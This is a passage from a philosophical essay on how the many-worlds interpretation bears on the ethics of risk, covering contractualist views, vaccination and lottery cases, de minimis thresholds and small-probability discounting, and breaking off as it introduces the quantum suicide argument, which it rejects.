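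Probability alone doesn't determine whether an act counts as endangering someone. Tenenbaum jokes that, given his driving and his terrible aim, a passenger might be more likely to die in his car than if he fired a few shots at them from ten metres away. Only the shooting counts as endangering them. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, also distinguishes risk as probability from a conception of risk that he connects with what is normal. This might help distinguish the clinic from the road. When a drive ends in a death, something has usually gone wrong, but a radioactive atom that decays is behaving normally.

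In a single world, running the machine would probably count as endangering the bystander, and the operator would have to decide whether the pain relief was a significant enough good. In many-worlds, it is less clear that "endangering" is the right description. Tenenbaum says that someone who knowingly kills breaks the rule against killing, even if they foresee the death without wanting it. He also thinks people can usually know that they aren't killing anyone.

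Whether they can still know this depends on the earlier dispute about uncertainty. If Saunders is right that people about to branch should be uncertain what will happen to them, the operator doesn't know that they will kill, and Tenenbaum's rules work as before. If Greaves is right that people about to branch should expect every outcome, the operator knows that the machine will kill someone, and drivers know the same about their cars. Tenenbaum could treat killing on a few thin branches as a separate kind of act with a more lenient rule. That would fit his general approach, but the kind of act someone performs would then depend partly on branch weight.

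A ban that covers only intended killing is less vulnerable. The operator doesn't want the bystander to die, and the death doesn't help relieve anyone's pain, whereas a murderer wants a death on every branch. The intention exists before the branching, so every successor remembers the same one. But this ban would also let the operator run a machine that killed on branches of weight 0.999, as long as the death was an unwanted side effect. Another rule has to limit side effects, and the operator will probably need the branch weights to apply it.

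The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) argues that a quantum multiverse destroys the part of ethics concerned with consequences, because everything happens whatever anyone does. That leaves at most the rules about one's own conduct, and he doubts that even those survive. If a person goes down every branch, they act well on some and badly on others. If branching instead replaces them with new people, someone deciding whether to insult or comfort a sufferer will do neither, since one descendant insults the sufferer and another comforts them. *Many worlds and moral responsibility* (2024) similarly argues that responsibility requires a continuing self and free action, and that many-worlds puts both in question.

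Pruss assumes that both decisions occur whatever the person is like. Wallace told 80,000 Hours that he thinks reasoned decisions mostly don't branch in this way. If Wallace is right, the operator can make one decision before the atom's behaviour produces different branches, and a ban on intentions can apply to that decision. Otherwise, intention-based bans have as serious a problem as the other bans.

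### Weighted caring and the refusal to add

An operator who rejects aggregation may also refuse to switch on the machine, because they compare the bystander's claim with each patient's claim separately. Kent calls the Everettian decision rule "Born-weighted mean utilitarianism", which suggests that such an operator can't use it.

Wallace's axioms require the operator to add up good and bad results across branches, so the good results on branches of total weight 0.999 must be set against the death on the remaining 0.001. The axioms don't require anyone to add up benefits within a branch. The operator can give the same low utility to every branch on which the machine kills someone, whether it also relieves ten people or ten billion.

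In a single world, that sum compares possible futures. Price objects in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that if many-worlds is true, all of those futures are real, so the sum sets benefits to some people against the death of someone else. The bystander on a fatal branch loses everything that any murder victim loses, and it is hard to see why the branch's low weight should weaken their complaint.

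The best reply is that weight can affect the strength of a claim without anyone adding claims together. Seth Lazar (2017) argues that harming an innocent person is objectively worse when the harm was more likely. In one of his examples, a demolition worker is about to destroy a building after a check has found no sign of anyone inside. If someone dies in there anyway, the worker has wronged them less seriously than if there had been voices. By the same reasoning, the operator might wrong the bystander less seriously when the fatal branches have less weight, even though the bystander who dies in them is just as real.

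Suppose the operator thinks that avoiding a certain death is 100,000 times as important as relieving one person's pain. With a fatal weight of 1 in 1,000, the bystander's claim is still 100 times as strong as any patient's, so the machine stays off whether there are 10,000 patients or 10 billion. If the fatal weight were 1 in a million, the bystander's claim would be a tenth as strong as a patient's, and the operator could run the machine even for a single patient.

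This rule permits driving but still forbids trading a life for many small benefits. Lazar's argument supports it only in part. Even if a less likely harm is less wrong, the wrong may not shrink in exact proportion, as it must if a one-in-a-million death is to matter less than a pain. Someone who refuses to add up suffering can't use the earlier argument for proportion, which split a heavier branch into equal ones and counted the sufferers. It is also unclear whose claim the operator is discounting. Before the run, the bystander faces death on a branch of small weight, while the bystander on the fatal branch is certain to die. Contractualists, who ask whether a rule is justifiable to each person, disagree about which of them matters.

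The rule has more trouble when there are many possible victims. Tenenbaum imagines that his car contains a virus which will escape if he drives to a shop for running shoes. The virus will spread quickly around the world until it reaches the one person who isn't immune at that moment, and kill them. Someone is almost certain to die, though each person's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion. Tenenbaum thinks he obviously may not drive. He uses the case against Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who hold that only individuals have claims, so nobody has a claim based on the combined risk.

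If quantum chance determined the virus's path, almost every branch would contain a victim, and different people would die on different branches. Each person's death would have a weight of about 1 in 7 billion, so each person's claim would be weaker than a mild wish for new shoes. An operator who compares claims only one at a time would let Tenenbaum go.

To stop him, they have to add together the deaths of different people on different branches. They could still refuse to add pains, by holding that only claims of the same kind add up. The deaths from the virus would then have a total weight of almost 1, and the death at the clinic a weight of 0.001. But the operator would need a way to decide when a total is too large. The simplest is a limit on the weight of killing, which two acts can exceed together even if each is permitted on its own.

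## Judging a risk by people's chances or by its victims

An operator who compares claims one at a time has to decide whether the bystander's claim rests on the small chance of death or on the death itself. Contractualists disagree about this, and their dispute looks different if the dead bystander and the living one are both real.

Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed in most detail, holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individual people's complaints because they object that utilitarians treat everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one enormous person. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer has a complaint as strong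 as his, so the rescuer should stop the broadcast however many viewers it would annoy.

When an act only risks harming someone, it is unclear how strong that person's complaint is. Ex ante contractualists, including Johann Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar, look at each person's prospects when the agent acts, so a small chance of death gives someone only a weak complaint. Ex post contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz and Michael Otsuka, ask what the agent could say to whoever ends up harmed. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents a dilemma. Contractualists will struggle to justify most public policy if actual outcomes count, but their theory starts to look like the cost-benefit analysis they wanted to avoid if only expectations count. James recommends the ex ante version despite this problem.

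### Three vaccination programmes

Suppose a disease will make each of 1,000 people lose the use of a leg, and a health service can prevent this with any of three vaccines. Vaccine A gives each person an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal reaction. Vaccine B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning toxic after the injections and killing everyone. With vaccine C, exactly one random dose of the 1,000 turns lethal after the injections. The victims take several days to die.

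In all three programmes, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of deaths is one. But the probability that somebody dies is about 0.632 with A (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), 0.001 with B and 1 with C.

An ex ante contractualist will treat the programmes alike. If a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worth taking to save a leg, each programme is in everyone's interest. Frick's argument for this view starts with a single patient, for whom the vaccine would clearly be right. Adding a second patient in the same position makes no difference to the first, and neither does adding a third. Once the health service has treated a thousand patients this way, it has carried out programme A without having to weigh one person's interests against another's.

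Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, adds that what an ex post rule permits can depend on who is in charge. He imagines a water treatment that will save every Californian's little finger but gives each person a 1 in 40 million chance of death. Across the whole state, somebody will probably die. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance that anyone dies is just over 1%. An ex post rule could therefore forbid the state to use the treatment while allowing every county to use it on the same people.

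*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) contains probably the best argument on the other side. Teresa can treat two children who are going blind, Adam and Bill, with either of two medicines. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, which scores 0.8 on a scale where full sight scores 1. The second would give one child full sight and leave the other with a severe impairment, which scores 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one who gets full sight. The second medicine has an expected score of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian of either child would choose it.

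But the guardians agree only because they don't know what will happen. If they knew, the unlucky child's guardian would object, and Teresa would side with that child because she gives priority to whoever is worst off. She can't tell which child will be unlucky, but she knows she would choose the first medicine whatever she learned. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should therefore choose it now.

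For anyone who thinks that 999 legs can't outweigh a life, this reasoning rules out programme C, because full information would always reveal a victim. It doesn't rule out A or B, because a fully informed health service would use B 999 times in 1,000 and would use A whenever nobody was going to react badly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument doesn't apply to risks to a single person, or to cases like B in which everyone shares the same fate.

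Steuwer thinks certainty of harm is too fragile a basis for a moral distinction. If programme C had a tiny chance of killing nobody, full information would no longer always favour the same choice, although nothing important would have changed. An ex post contractualist could instead discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anybody is harmed, multiplying it by 0.632 for A, 0.001 for B and 1 for C. But this makes B look almost harmless, even though it kills as many people on average as C. Treating the programmes equally would require adding up 1,000 tiny complaints against B, and Steuwer sees no way to allow that without also adding up the football fans' complaints.

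### The same programmes in many worlds

All of these arguments assume a single world. Price's comparison of branching with distributive justice is one of the few published links between many-worlds quantum mechanics and this dispute. Applying the arguments of Frick, Steuwer, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve to branches requires steps that they have not defended and might reject.

Suppose quantum chance decides who reacts badly to the vaccines. The probabilities then become branch weights:

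| Programme | Weight of branches where somebody dies | Average deaths on those branches | Weight of branches where a given person dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.632 | 1.58 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

All three programmes are now certain to have victims, and each of the 1,000 people is a victim on some branch. The programmes differ in how they spread the deaths across branches. On each of C's branches, one person dies and the other 999 keep their legs. On B's fatal branches everyone dies, so the vaccine benefits people only on other branches.

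This seems to favour the ex post view. According to Steuwer, Reibetanz lets an agent anticipate a victim's complaint only when somebody is certain to suffer, and in many-worlds that condition holds for A and B as well as C. But it also holds for vaccinating a single patient, so the rule would forbid almost everything, as a ban on killing on any branch would. To avoid this, ex post contractualists could discount complaints by branch weight. They would then get the same three numbers as before and face Steuwer's objection about B. They also could no longer justify the discount by saying there might be no victim.

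They do have a better answer to another of Steuwer's objections. He imagines the US president apologising in advance to "the Californian who is going to die", before chance has determined who that is. Steuwer says the apology is addressed to "a compound of different individuals across different possible worlds", not to any particular person. If the president decides against the policy, there will never be a fact about whom the decision saved. In many-worlds, the health service could write to all 1,000 people by name before the injections to tell each of them that they will have a successor who dies. If it cancelled the programme, it would know whose successors it had saved.

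Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that people owe justification only to those who exist or will exist. In one example, someone must either pull the trigger of a revolver aimed at a person, with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because it may contain nobody who could complain. In many-worlds, if a quantum event after the choice determines whether the box is filled, somebody will be inside on branches of total weight 1/6, and this reason disappears. But if the event happened yesterday, the person choosing is already on a branch where the box is either full or empty, and Zameska's reason still applies.

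Many-worlds also supports the ex ante view. In a single world, a vaccinated person has a 0.999 chance of keeping the leg, whereas in many-worlds, successors with a total weight of 0.999 actually keep it. Measured by weight, everyone gets the same share of good and bad successors in all three programmes. If this share is what matters, the difference between judging chances and judging outcomes largely disappears, because the shares are the outcomes.

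Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument then counts against their own conclusion. Suppose quantum chance decides which child the second medicine favours. Adam's guardian can know everything about the future and still see the same prospect as before: fully sighted successors with half of the weight and severely impaired ones with the other half. Bill's guardian sees the same prospect for Bill. If each guardian represents all of a child's successors, in proportion to their weights, the second medicine still scores 0.825 for each child, so both guardians choose it with full information.

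But perhaps each successor should have their own guardian. The guardians of the impaired Adam and the impaired Bill would then object, and they would be just as well informed. The original argument also still works if worlds diverge and never split, because each child then has only one future and a guardian could know which.

A similar problem arises in a single world. Steuwer, adapting a case by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, describes a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor doesn't know which has which. There is no conflict if the doctor thinks of them by name, because their prospects are identical, but if the doctor thinks of them as "the patient with x" and "the patient with y", the treatment that helps one will harm the other. The *ex ante Pareto* principle says that an agent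 should choose whatever has the best prospects for everyone. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that this principle isn't completely defined. With branches, the health service also has to decide whether "everyone" means the 1,000 people who come for their injections or the successors who live with the results.

### Whether one successor's gain can justify another's loss

The dispute therefore depends on whether benefits to a person's other successors can make up for the harm to the one who suffers. Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes* stresses that individuals on different branches should be treated as distinct persons, even if they descended from the same individual. If that is right, adding up gains and losses across someone's successors looks like the mistake contractualists accuse utilitarians of making. Frick's argument would fail at the first patient,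 because even one vaccination would involve weighing some people's legs against another person's life. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve could no longer set aside risks to a single person, because quantum risks would always affect several people.

Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, describes a conflict that shows how much this would rule out. Most people think it is wrong to cure any number of headaches rather than save a life, but fine to cure someone's headache at a negligible risk to that person's life. Dougherty imagines a patient who has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to save the patient but leaves them with a headache. The other cures both the poisoning and the headache, but has a one in a billion chance of doing nothing. Giving one patient the second antidote seems permissible, and so does giving it to each patient after that. Over a long enough series, about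 one patient in a billion will almost certainly die while the rest lose their headaches, a trade most people reject. Dougherty doesn't say which of the two beliefs they should give up.

If the second antidote depends on quantum chance, a single dose produces this pattern. The patient dies on branches with a total weight of one in a billion and loses the headache on all the others. Someone who refuses to trade lives for headaches and regards the patient's successors as separate people must refuse even the first dose. Someone who counts the successors' relief as a benefit to the patient can allow it, but still faces Dougherty's original problem once billions of patients have been treated.

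Like the patient who wakes up without legs, the dying successor gets no compensation from the others' good health. But the victim of a risk in a single world gets no compensation either. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve note that a chance of a benefit has no value for someone's well-being once the benefit has failed to arrive. If Frick can justify programme A to its victims in a single world, it is because the vaccine was a good bet for each of them when they had it. The same justification seems available in many-worlds, since the bet was good because of the vaccine's effects on all of a person's successors. So the ex ante contractualists who lose an argument in many-worlds are those who relied on there probably being no victim, rather than on each person's interests.

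Steuwer's own version of the ex ante view is harder to apply to many-worlds. He distinguishes doomed victims from luckless ones. If a vaccine kills anyone with a certain gene, a person with that gene is doomed, and can object that their death was certain even if nobody knows who they are. If it kills through a random mutation, the victim is luckless and has a weaker complaint, because they could have survived. On the many-worlds picture, the person with the gene dies on every branch, while the victim of a quantum mutation has other successors who survive and benefit from the vaccine. If those benefits count as benefits to the victim, Steuwer's distinction becomes more important. But if the successor who dies is a separate person, that successor was never going to be one of the survivors, and seems as doomed as the person with the gene.

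None of this helps the clinic's operator much. The vaccinated people who survive keep their legs, but the bystander's surviving successors would have been just as well off if the machine had stayed off. So even if one successor's gain can make up for another's loss, none of the bystander's successors gains anything from the machine.

### Consent across branches

The vaccination programmes are easier to defend if everyone agrees to take part. In a single world, an adult who knowingly accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to save a leg has little complaint against the doctor if the vaccine proves fatal. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve question relying on such agreement, because the person may agree only because they lack information, and because respect for autonomy extends only to choices the person has a right to make.

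The first doubt largely disappears for quantum risks. Steuwer argues that if a risk is truly chancy, people can know every relevant fact about themselves and still want to take it. A patient who accepts many-worlds can know even more, including that successors of total weight 0.999 will keep the leg and that the others will die, so the patient can give better-informed consent to the gamble than anyone in a single world could.

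The second doubt becomes more serious, because the patient is agreeing to a death that only some successors will suffer. Signing the form is like agreeing to ordinary surgery if the successors are all the patient, but more like signing for one's children if they are separate people. Parents may accept a risk to a child for that child's own good, but they may not let one child die so that the others can walk. The comparison isn't exact, because the dying successor remembers signing and had the same reasons as the survivors. That probably weakens the complaint against the doctor, but the patient may still not have been entitled to decide for every successor.

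Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also distinguish agents whom people have asked to look after their interests from public officials, who must consider how the worst-off people will fare. Their example is a US task force that recommended in 2009 against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Screening would still have prevented some early deaths. Many-worlds would change little here. A tumour that a scan could find today already exists and will be present on every branch from now on, like the poison in the pharmacist's unlabelled bottle. Skipping the scan therefore can't be justified to the woman who has the tumour by saying that her other successors benefit from avoiding an unnecessary scan.

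### Sharing one heart

Suppose Ann and Ben both need a heart transplant, and there is only one heart. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin would be fairer than just giving the heart to one of them, though one lives and the other dies either way. The philosopher John Broome thinks the loser of a lottery has grounds for complaint, but would have stronger grounds if they had never had a chance of winning. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two explanations of why a lottery may be fair. One is that it prevents favouritism, and the other is that it gives each person an equal chance, which is itself valuable.

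If the toss depends on quantum chance and many-worlds is true, Ann gets the heart in branches with half of the total weight, and Ben gets it in the rest. This seems to strengthen the second explanation, although neither Diamond nor Broome was writing about branches. In a single world the loser gets only a chance of a heart, but in many-worlds Ann and Ben each receive a transplant in some branches, so the toss comes close to dividing the heart between them.

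But on every branch, either Ann or Ben dies without a heart. If the transplant on the other branch counts as a benefit to the person who dies, the toss has treated them equally. If it doesn't, Ann and Ben each have two successors, one with a heart and one without, and the second has received nothing. The toss has still prevented favouritism, but a sealed list that nobody could influence would have done that too.

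Steuwer points out that a lottery based on whose birthday comes first in the year involves no objective chance, even if nobody knows the birthdays. In many-worlds, the person with the later birthday dies on every branch. Steuwer thinks coin tosses do involve chance at the level at which people make choices, even if physics determines how each one lands. But in many-worlds, an ordinary coin toss may be little better than the birthday lottery. If nothing quantum affects the toss, the coin will land the same way on almost every branch, and almost none of the loser's successors will get a heart.

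*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010) discusses an objection to valuing equal chances. Once the coin has landed heads, Ann is certain to get the heart and Ben is certain not to, so valuing equal chances seems to call for another toss. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal reply that a rule can take the past into account, so a second toss is unnecessary once there has been a first. With a quantum coin, Ben's successor on the heads branch would still welcome a second toss. But if the doctors toss again on both branches, Ann and Ben will each get the heart on branches with a total weight of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same as before, so the second toss would only change which of their successors get it.

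## Whether very small weights may be ignored

A *de minimis* threshold is a probability, or a branch weight, below which an agent ignores a possible harm. The term comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Few people consider the tiny chance that they will kill someone before they drive to the shops, and the philosopher Martin Smith says he would treat the risk of a fatal car accident as de minimis.

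Regulators do something similar. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that a risk of death below one in a million per year is "broadly acceptable". It compares this with a background risk of about one in a hundred per year, averaged over a lifetime, and notes that people accept similar or larger risks when they fly or use gas and electricity. It doesn't treat such a risk as zero, since it still expects firms to take reasonably practicable precautions, but it usually asks for nothing more.

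If many-worlds is true and such a risk comes from quantum chance, however, somebody gets hurt on some branch every time.

### Extreme caution and its victims

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, argues in BLTC's *Quantum Ethics?* that if many-worlds is true, even the best driver harms people on some low-weight branches. He therefore thinks people should drive "ultracautiously", not just carefully, and aim to minimise the number of branches on which they injure anyone. He notes that people treat remote dangers as impossible but buy lottery tickets despite the remote chance of winning, and he thinks natural selection gave us these habits for a world with only one history. He wants institutions everywhere to reconsider which risks are acceptable, and suggests that quantum supercomputers may eventually have to make our ethical decisions, because adding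 up suffering across branches could be too difficult for human brains.

Branches have no definite number, so Pearce's aim makes more sense as minimising the total weight of the branches on which a person injures others. But this requires more than driving slowly, because staying at home usually reduces that weight further.

Magnus Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, replies that caution also has risks. Suppose a doctor is driving to an emergency. At normal speed she kills a pedestrian on branches of weight 2 in 10 million, and at half speed on branches of weight 1 in 10 million. But driving slowly makes her late, and her patient dies on additional branches of weight 5 in 10 million. Pearce's rule favours driving slowly, because the doctor doesn't injure the patient herself. Vinding thinks someone who cares about suffering should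 try to reduce the total across all branches, which on these figures means driving at normal speed.

Vinding also argues that anyone who wants to minimise expected suffering should make the same choices whether there is one world or many. If he is right, Pearce can still criticise drivers who round small risks down to zero, but their mistake doesn't depend on many-worlds being true.

Vinding's other reply is that a very large universe would raise the same issue. Somewhere far away, people exactly like the doctor would be making the same trip, and some of them would kill a pedestrian. He asks why branches should change how she ought to drive if those distant trips don't. One could answer that the distant pedestrians are victims of other drivers, whereas the pedestrians on other branches die because of what she decides. This difference matters to someone who thinks people have a special responsibility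 for harm they cause themselves, but not to the altruists Vinding has in mind, who want less suffering whoever causes it. He admits that his conclusion may be biased, since it comes from a brain that "very much wants to preserve common sense".

### Catastrophes that swamp the sum

An agent who takes Vinding's advice and never ignores a branch has a different problem. Kent imagines a bet that brings a small gain or loss on branches with nearly all of the weight, but also creates a branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ with a utility of −10³⁰. That branch alone contributes

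10⁻²⁵ × (−10³⁰) = −100,000,

so it decides whether the agent should take the bet. The agent can't dismiss the figure as impossible, because the Deutsch–Wallace theorem puts no limit on utilities. Kent adds that people have no agreed limit on how bad it would be to destroy the Earth.

Sometimes the sum has no value at all. Suppose an act produces branches of weight 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the branch of weight 2⁻ⁿ has a utility of −3ⁿ. Each branch has half the weight of the one before but is three times as bad, so the contributions grow:

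−1.5, −2.25, −3.375, −5.0625, …

The total falls forever, and the agent can't compare it with that of another act that has the same problem.

Kent thinks real agents can do no better than exclude events below some weight and calculate with the rest, with no assurance that the result is close to the true value. In his series, the result depends entirely on the threshold. An agent who ignores weights below 10⁻⁶ keeps the first 19 branches and gets a total of about −6,650. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, the agent keeps the first 29 branches and gets about −383,500.

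He also mentions agents who judge an option by the successor at some fixed percentile, as the median rule does. Rare catastrophes hardly affect the 5th percentile, so these agents can usually calculate what to do. But the clinic's fatal branches have only 0.1% of the weight, so an operator using the 5th percentile would ignore the bystander completely. The percentile rule avoids Kent's problem only by setting a very high threshold below which weights are ignored.

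### Discounting small chances in a single world

Decision theorists have discussed ignoring small probabilities since 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it as a solution to what is now called the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and receives $2 if this takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although three games in four pay no more than $4. In a more recent puzzle, Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return, such as 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. However little Pascal believes the stranger, the stranger can promise enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

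Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake. Nicholas Smith defends a similar view. The usual alternative is to limit utilities, but Barrington describes a case of Monton's that a limit doesn't seem to solve. Someone with 1,000 days to live can stake 999 of them on a St Petersburg game that pays in days and stops after 999 tosses. The expected winnings equal the stake, yet the player has a 7 in 8 chance of being left with fewer than ten days.

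Petra Kosonen uses discounting to argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. According to Barrington, she argues that a risk may be small enough for each individual to ignore but too large for the group to ignore. For example, if risks below 1 in 500 may be ignored, each patient could ignore the danger from the vaccine that kills exactly one person in 1,000, even though somebody is certain to die.

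Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good epistemic reasons to treat a tiny probability as zero. These reasons seem strongest in cases like the mugger's, where the probability is little more than a guess. They are weaker for a radioactive atom, because a physicist can calculate the weight of the branches on which it decays.

Barrington thinks thresholds are too crude even when the probabilities are clear. In one of his examples, a clinician ignores any risk of killing a patient below 1 in 500,000. The clinic's vaccine is fatal once in 100 million doses, but a certain chemical turns it bright pink and makes it a hundred times deadlier. Both versions fall below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the safer one. Putting the threshold between the two risks would fix this, but the threshold would have to move whenever an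 even safer vaccine arrived. After that move, the clinician would prefer giving no vaccine to giving the original one, even though they preferred the original to no vaccine before the new one arrived.

Thresholds also apply no matter how bad an outcome is. Someone who disregards the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the drive to work would be just as willing to drive if hitting anyone would set off the world's nuclear weapons.

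Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff also distorts unrelated choices. Suppose a man has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is home, which is one random night a year. He ignores probabilities below 1 in 350, so he plays. A rich friend then offers him a bet that pays him $1 billion if the housemate is home and costs him a penny if not. He has to refuse this excellent bet because he has already treated the housemate's presence as impossible.

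### Dividing a harm until it disappears

Barrington's remaining objection, which also underlies the example of the two commanders and their missiles, is that thresholds depend on how finely an agent divides the outcomes. Suppose the clinic's operator ignores weights below 10⁻⁶. The fatal branches have a total weight of 10⁻³, so the operator has to consider them. An engineer then adds a dial that stops at one of 10,000 equally weighted positions and records the result. There are now 10,000 kinds of fatal branch, each with a weight of 10⁻⁷. An operator who applies the threshold to each kind separately can ignore the bystander, even though the total weight of the fatal branches is still 10⁻³.

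If there is only one world, the dial looks like a silly excuse, since at most one person dies wherever it stops. In many-worlds, each position of the dial belongs to a different branch with its own dead bystander, so the separate descriptions are accurate. The operator can't insist on the coarser description, because the physics doesn't favour one description over another.

Twenty recorded tosses of a quantum coin have 1,048,576 possible sequences, each with a weight slightly below 10⁻⁶. An agent who ignored every branch with a weight below 10⁻⁶ would therefore ignore the entire future. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) points out that some lotteries in a single world have only improbable outcomes, and it seems wrong to ignore any of them. If we describe branches in enough detail, every choice is a lottery of this kind.

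One response is to lower the threshold as the description becomes more detailed. Barrington examines this with a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because its chance of killing civilians is just below the threshold. Suppose he will also win one of a great many prizes if the missile works, each with a tiny probability. If the threshold stays where it is, he has to ignore every outcome in which the test succeeds and he wins a prize. If it drops far enough for those outcomes to count, the accident counts too, so the test is forbidden. Offering Morris a prize would then make it wrong for him to run a test that was permissible without one.

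### Adding up each kind of harm

The obvious fix is to add up the weights of all the branches on which a certain kind of harm occurs before applying the threshold. The dial then no longer makes a difference, because 10,000 branches of weight 10⁻⁷ have a total weight of 10⁻³.

The kinds have to be broad. If each possible victim's death were a separate kind, Tenenbaum could ignore the virus in his car, since each person's risk is only about 1 in 7 billion. The HSE's one in a million figure is for the risk to an individual, so using it alone would also let him ignore the virus. But the HSE has a separate limit for industrial disasters. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

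Even with broad kinds, the repair fails when many people act. Suppose ten million people each make one car journey, and each journey independently kills somebody on branches of weight 10⁻⁷. Every driver is well below a threshold of 10⁻⁶. But the weight of the branches on which at least one of them kills somebody is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

We can at least tell a clinic that runs its machine every week to consider its whole programme, but each of these drivers makes only one journey and may not know about the others.

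Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a threshold will either have people ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. Terje Aven and a co-author defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) returned to their argument that thresholds cause problems whether people apply them locally or globally. In the drivers' case, for example, a threshold for each journey permits all ten million, while a threshold for all the journeys together forbids each one because of what strangers are doing, and no driver could work out the total.

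A risk of "one in a million" also means little without a stated period. The HSE uses one in a million per year, while the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987) uses one in a million over a lifetime, for the risk of cancer in test animals. Over 80 years, an annual risk of one in a million adds up to about 80 in a million. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they concern different dangers.

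An agent who multiplies every harm by its weight avoids these difficulties. Each journey counts as 10⁻⁷ of a death, and all of them together count as one death, however the agent groups them. The benefits of most journeys probably outweigh 10⁻⁷ of a death, so the agent can keep driving while still counting the deaths.

The best reason to have a threshold seems to be that nobody has time to consider every small risk. Little is lost by ignoring a harm if its weight multiplied by its badness is less than the trouble of thinking about it. This reason doesn't assume that the harm won't happen, so it is as good in many-worlds as in a single world. But it justifies ignoring only harms that are small once weighted, and the harms in the nuclear car case and in Kent's branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ are not. An agent who never discounts small weights has to base the decision about the bet on that branch, while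 an agent who ignores all weights below a fixed threshold above 10⁻²⁵ has to disregard it even if it contains the worst catastrophe imaginable. Both policies are unattractive, and choosing between them would be no easier if there were only one world.

### Whether there is a victim to ignore

Price thinks people in a single world discount unlikely victims because they are confident those victims won't exist. He adds that degrees of belief have a limited resolution, or "epistemic grain". Differences in probability smaller than this have no practical significance, and people act as if the unlikely alternatives didn't exist. If someone does turn out to be harmed, Price says he might be culpable for his false belief, but not for acting on it. Drivers who accept many-worlds don't have this excuse, because they know the victims exist.

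Tappenden offers a possible way to restore the uncertainty. He argues that an event that is certain to occur can still have a low objective probability. Before rolling a quantum die, he is certain that a six will occur on some branch, but his confidence that he will observe a six is only 1/6. Similarly, a driver could be almost certain of not observing a crash. This might explain the driver's calm, but it isn't a reason to treat the pedestrian as non-existent, because the pedestrian on the crash branch dies whether or not the driver expected to observe the crash.

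The economist Robin Hanson (2001), in *When Worlds Collide*, suggests that some very small branches may contain nobody. Decoherence never removes interference completely. If a large branch leaks an amplitude of 10⁻²⁰ into a branch whose own amplitude is 10⁻³⁰, the leak is ten billion times larger than the smaller branch's own amplitude. Hanson thinks this could "mangle" the smaller branch. According to a summary of *When Worlds Collide*, its observers might cease to exist or might remember events from the larger branch instead. Hanson hoped to derive the Born rule by counting the branches that survive, so his proposal is open to the objection that there is no definite number of branches.

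If Hanson is right, physics provides a cutoff below which there may be no victims. But the cutoff depends on the size of the whole world, not on its share of the driver's present branch. A crash on one ten-millionth of that branch might be far above the cutoff, and if the driver's own world is already close to it, the people who get home safely are in danger too. New Scientist's *Is our universe about to be mangled?* reports that Hanson puts most universes near or below the cutoff, so ours could be mangled at any moment. He told the magazine that this might be peaceful, or might be like suddenly "boiling everything". A pedestrian on a thin branch could also be hit and suffer before any mangling took place.

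## Killing someone who survives in other branches

A pedestrian who dies on a low-weight branch usually has successors on other branches who get home safely. It is tempting to think that this makes the death less serious. An argument that philosophers call quantum suicide goes further and concludes that someone with a living successor on any branch has lost nothing. It gives nobody a reason to risk a life, their own or anyone else's, and Papineau, Wallace and Carroll, who all defend many-worlds, reject it. (Anyone who is thinking about suicide, for whatever reason, can call a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

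The argument matters for ethics because it leaves out the branches in which a person is dead. Anyone who excuses a killing by pointing to the victim's successors in other branches has to leave out those branches too.

### The argument and its history

Suppose a quantum event will kill a person instantly on branches with half of the total weight and leave them unharmed on the rest. The argument then runs:

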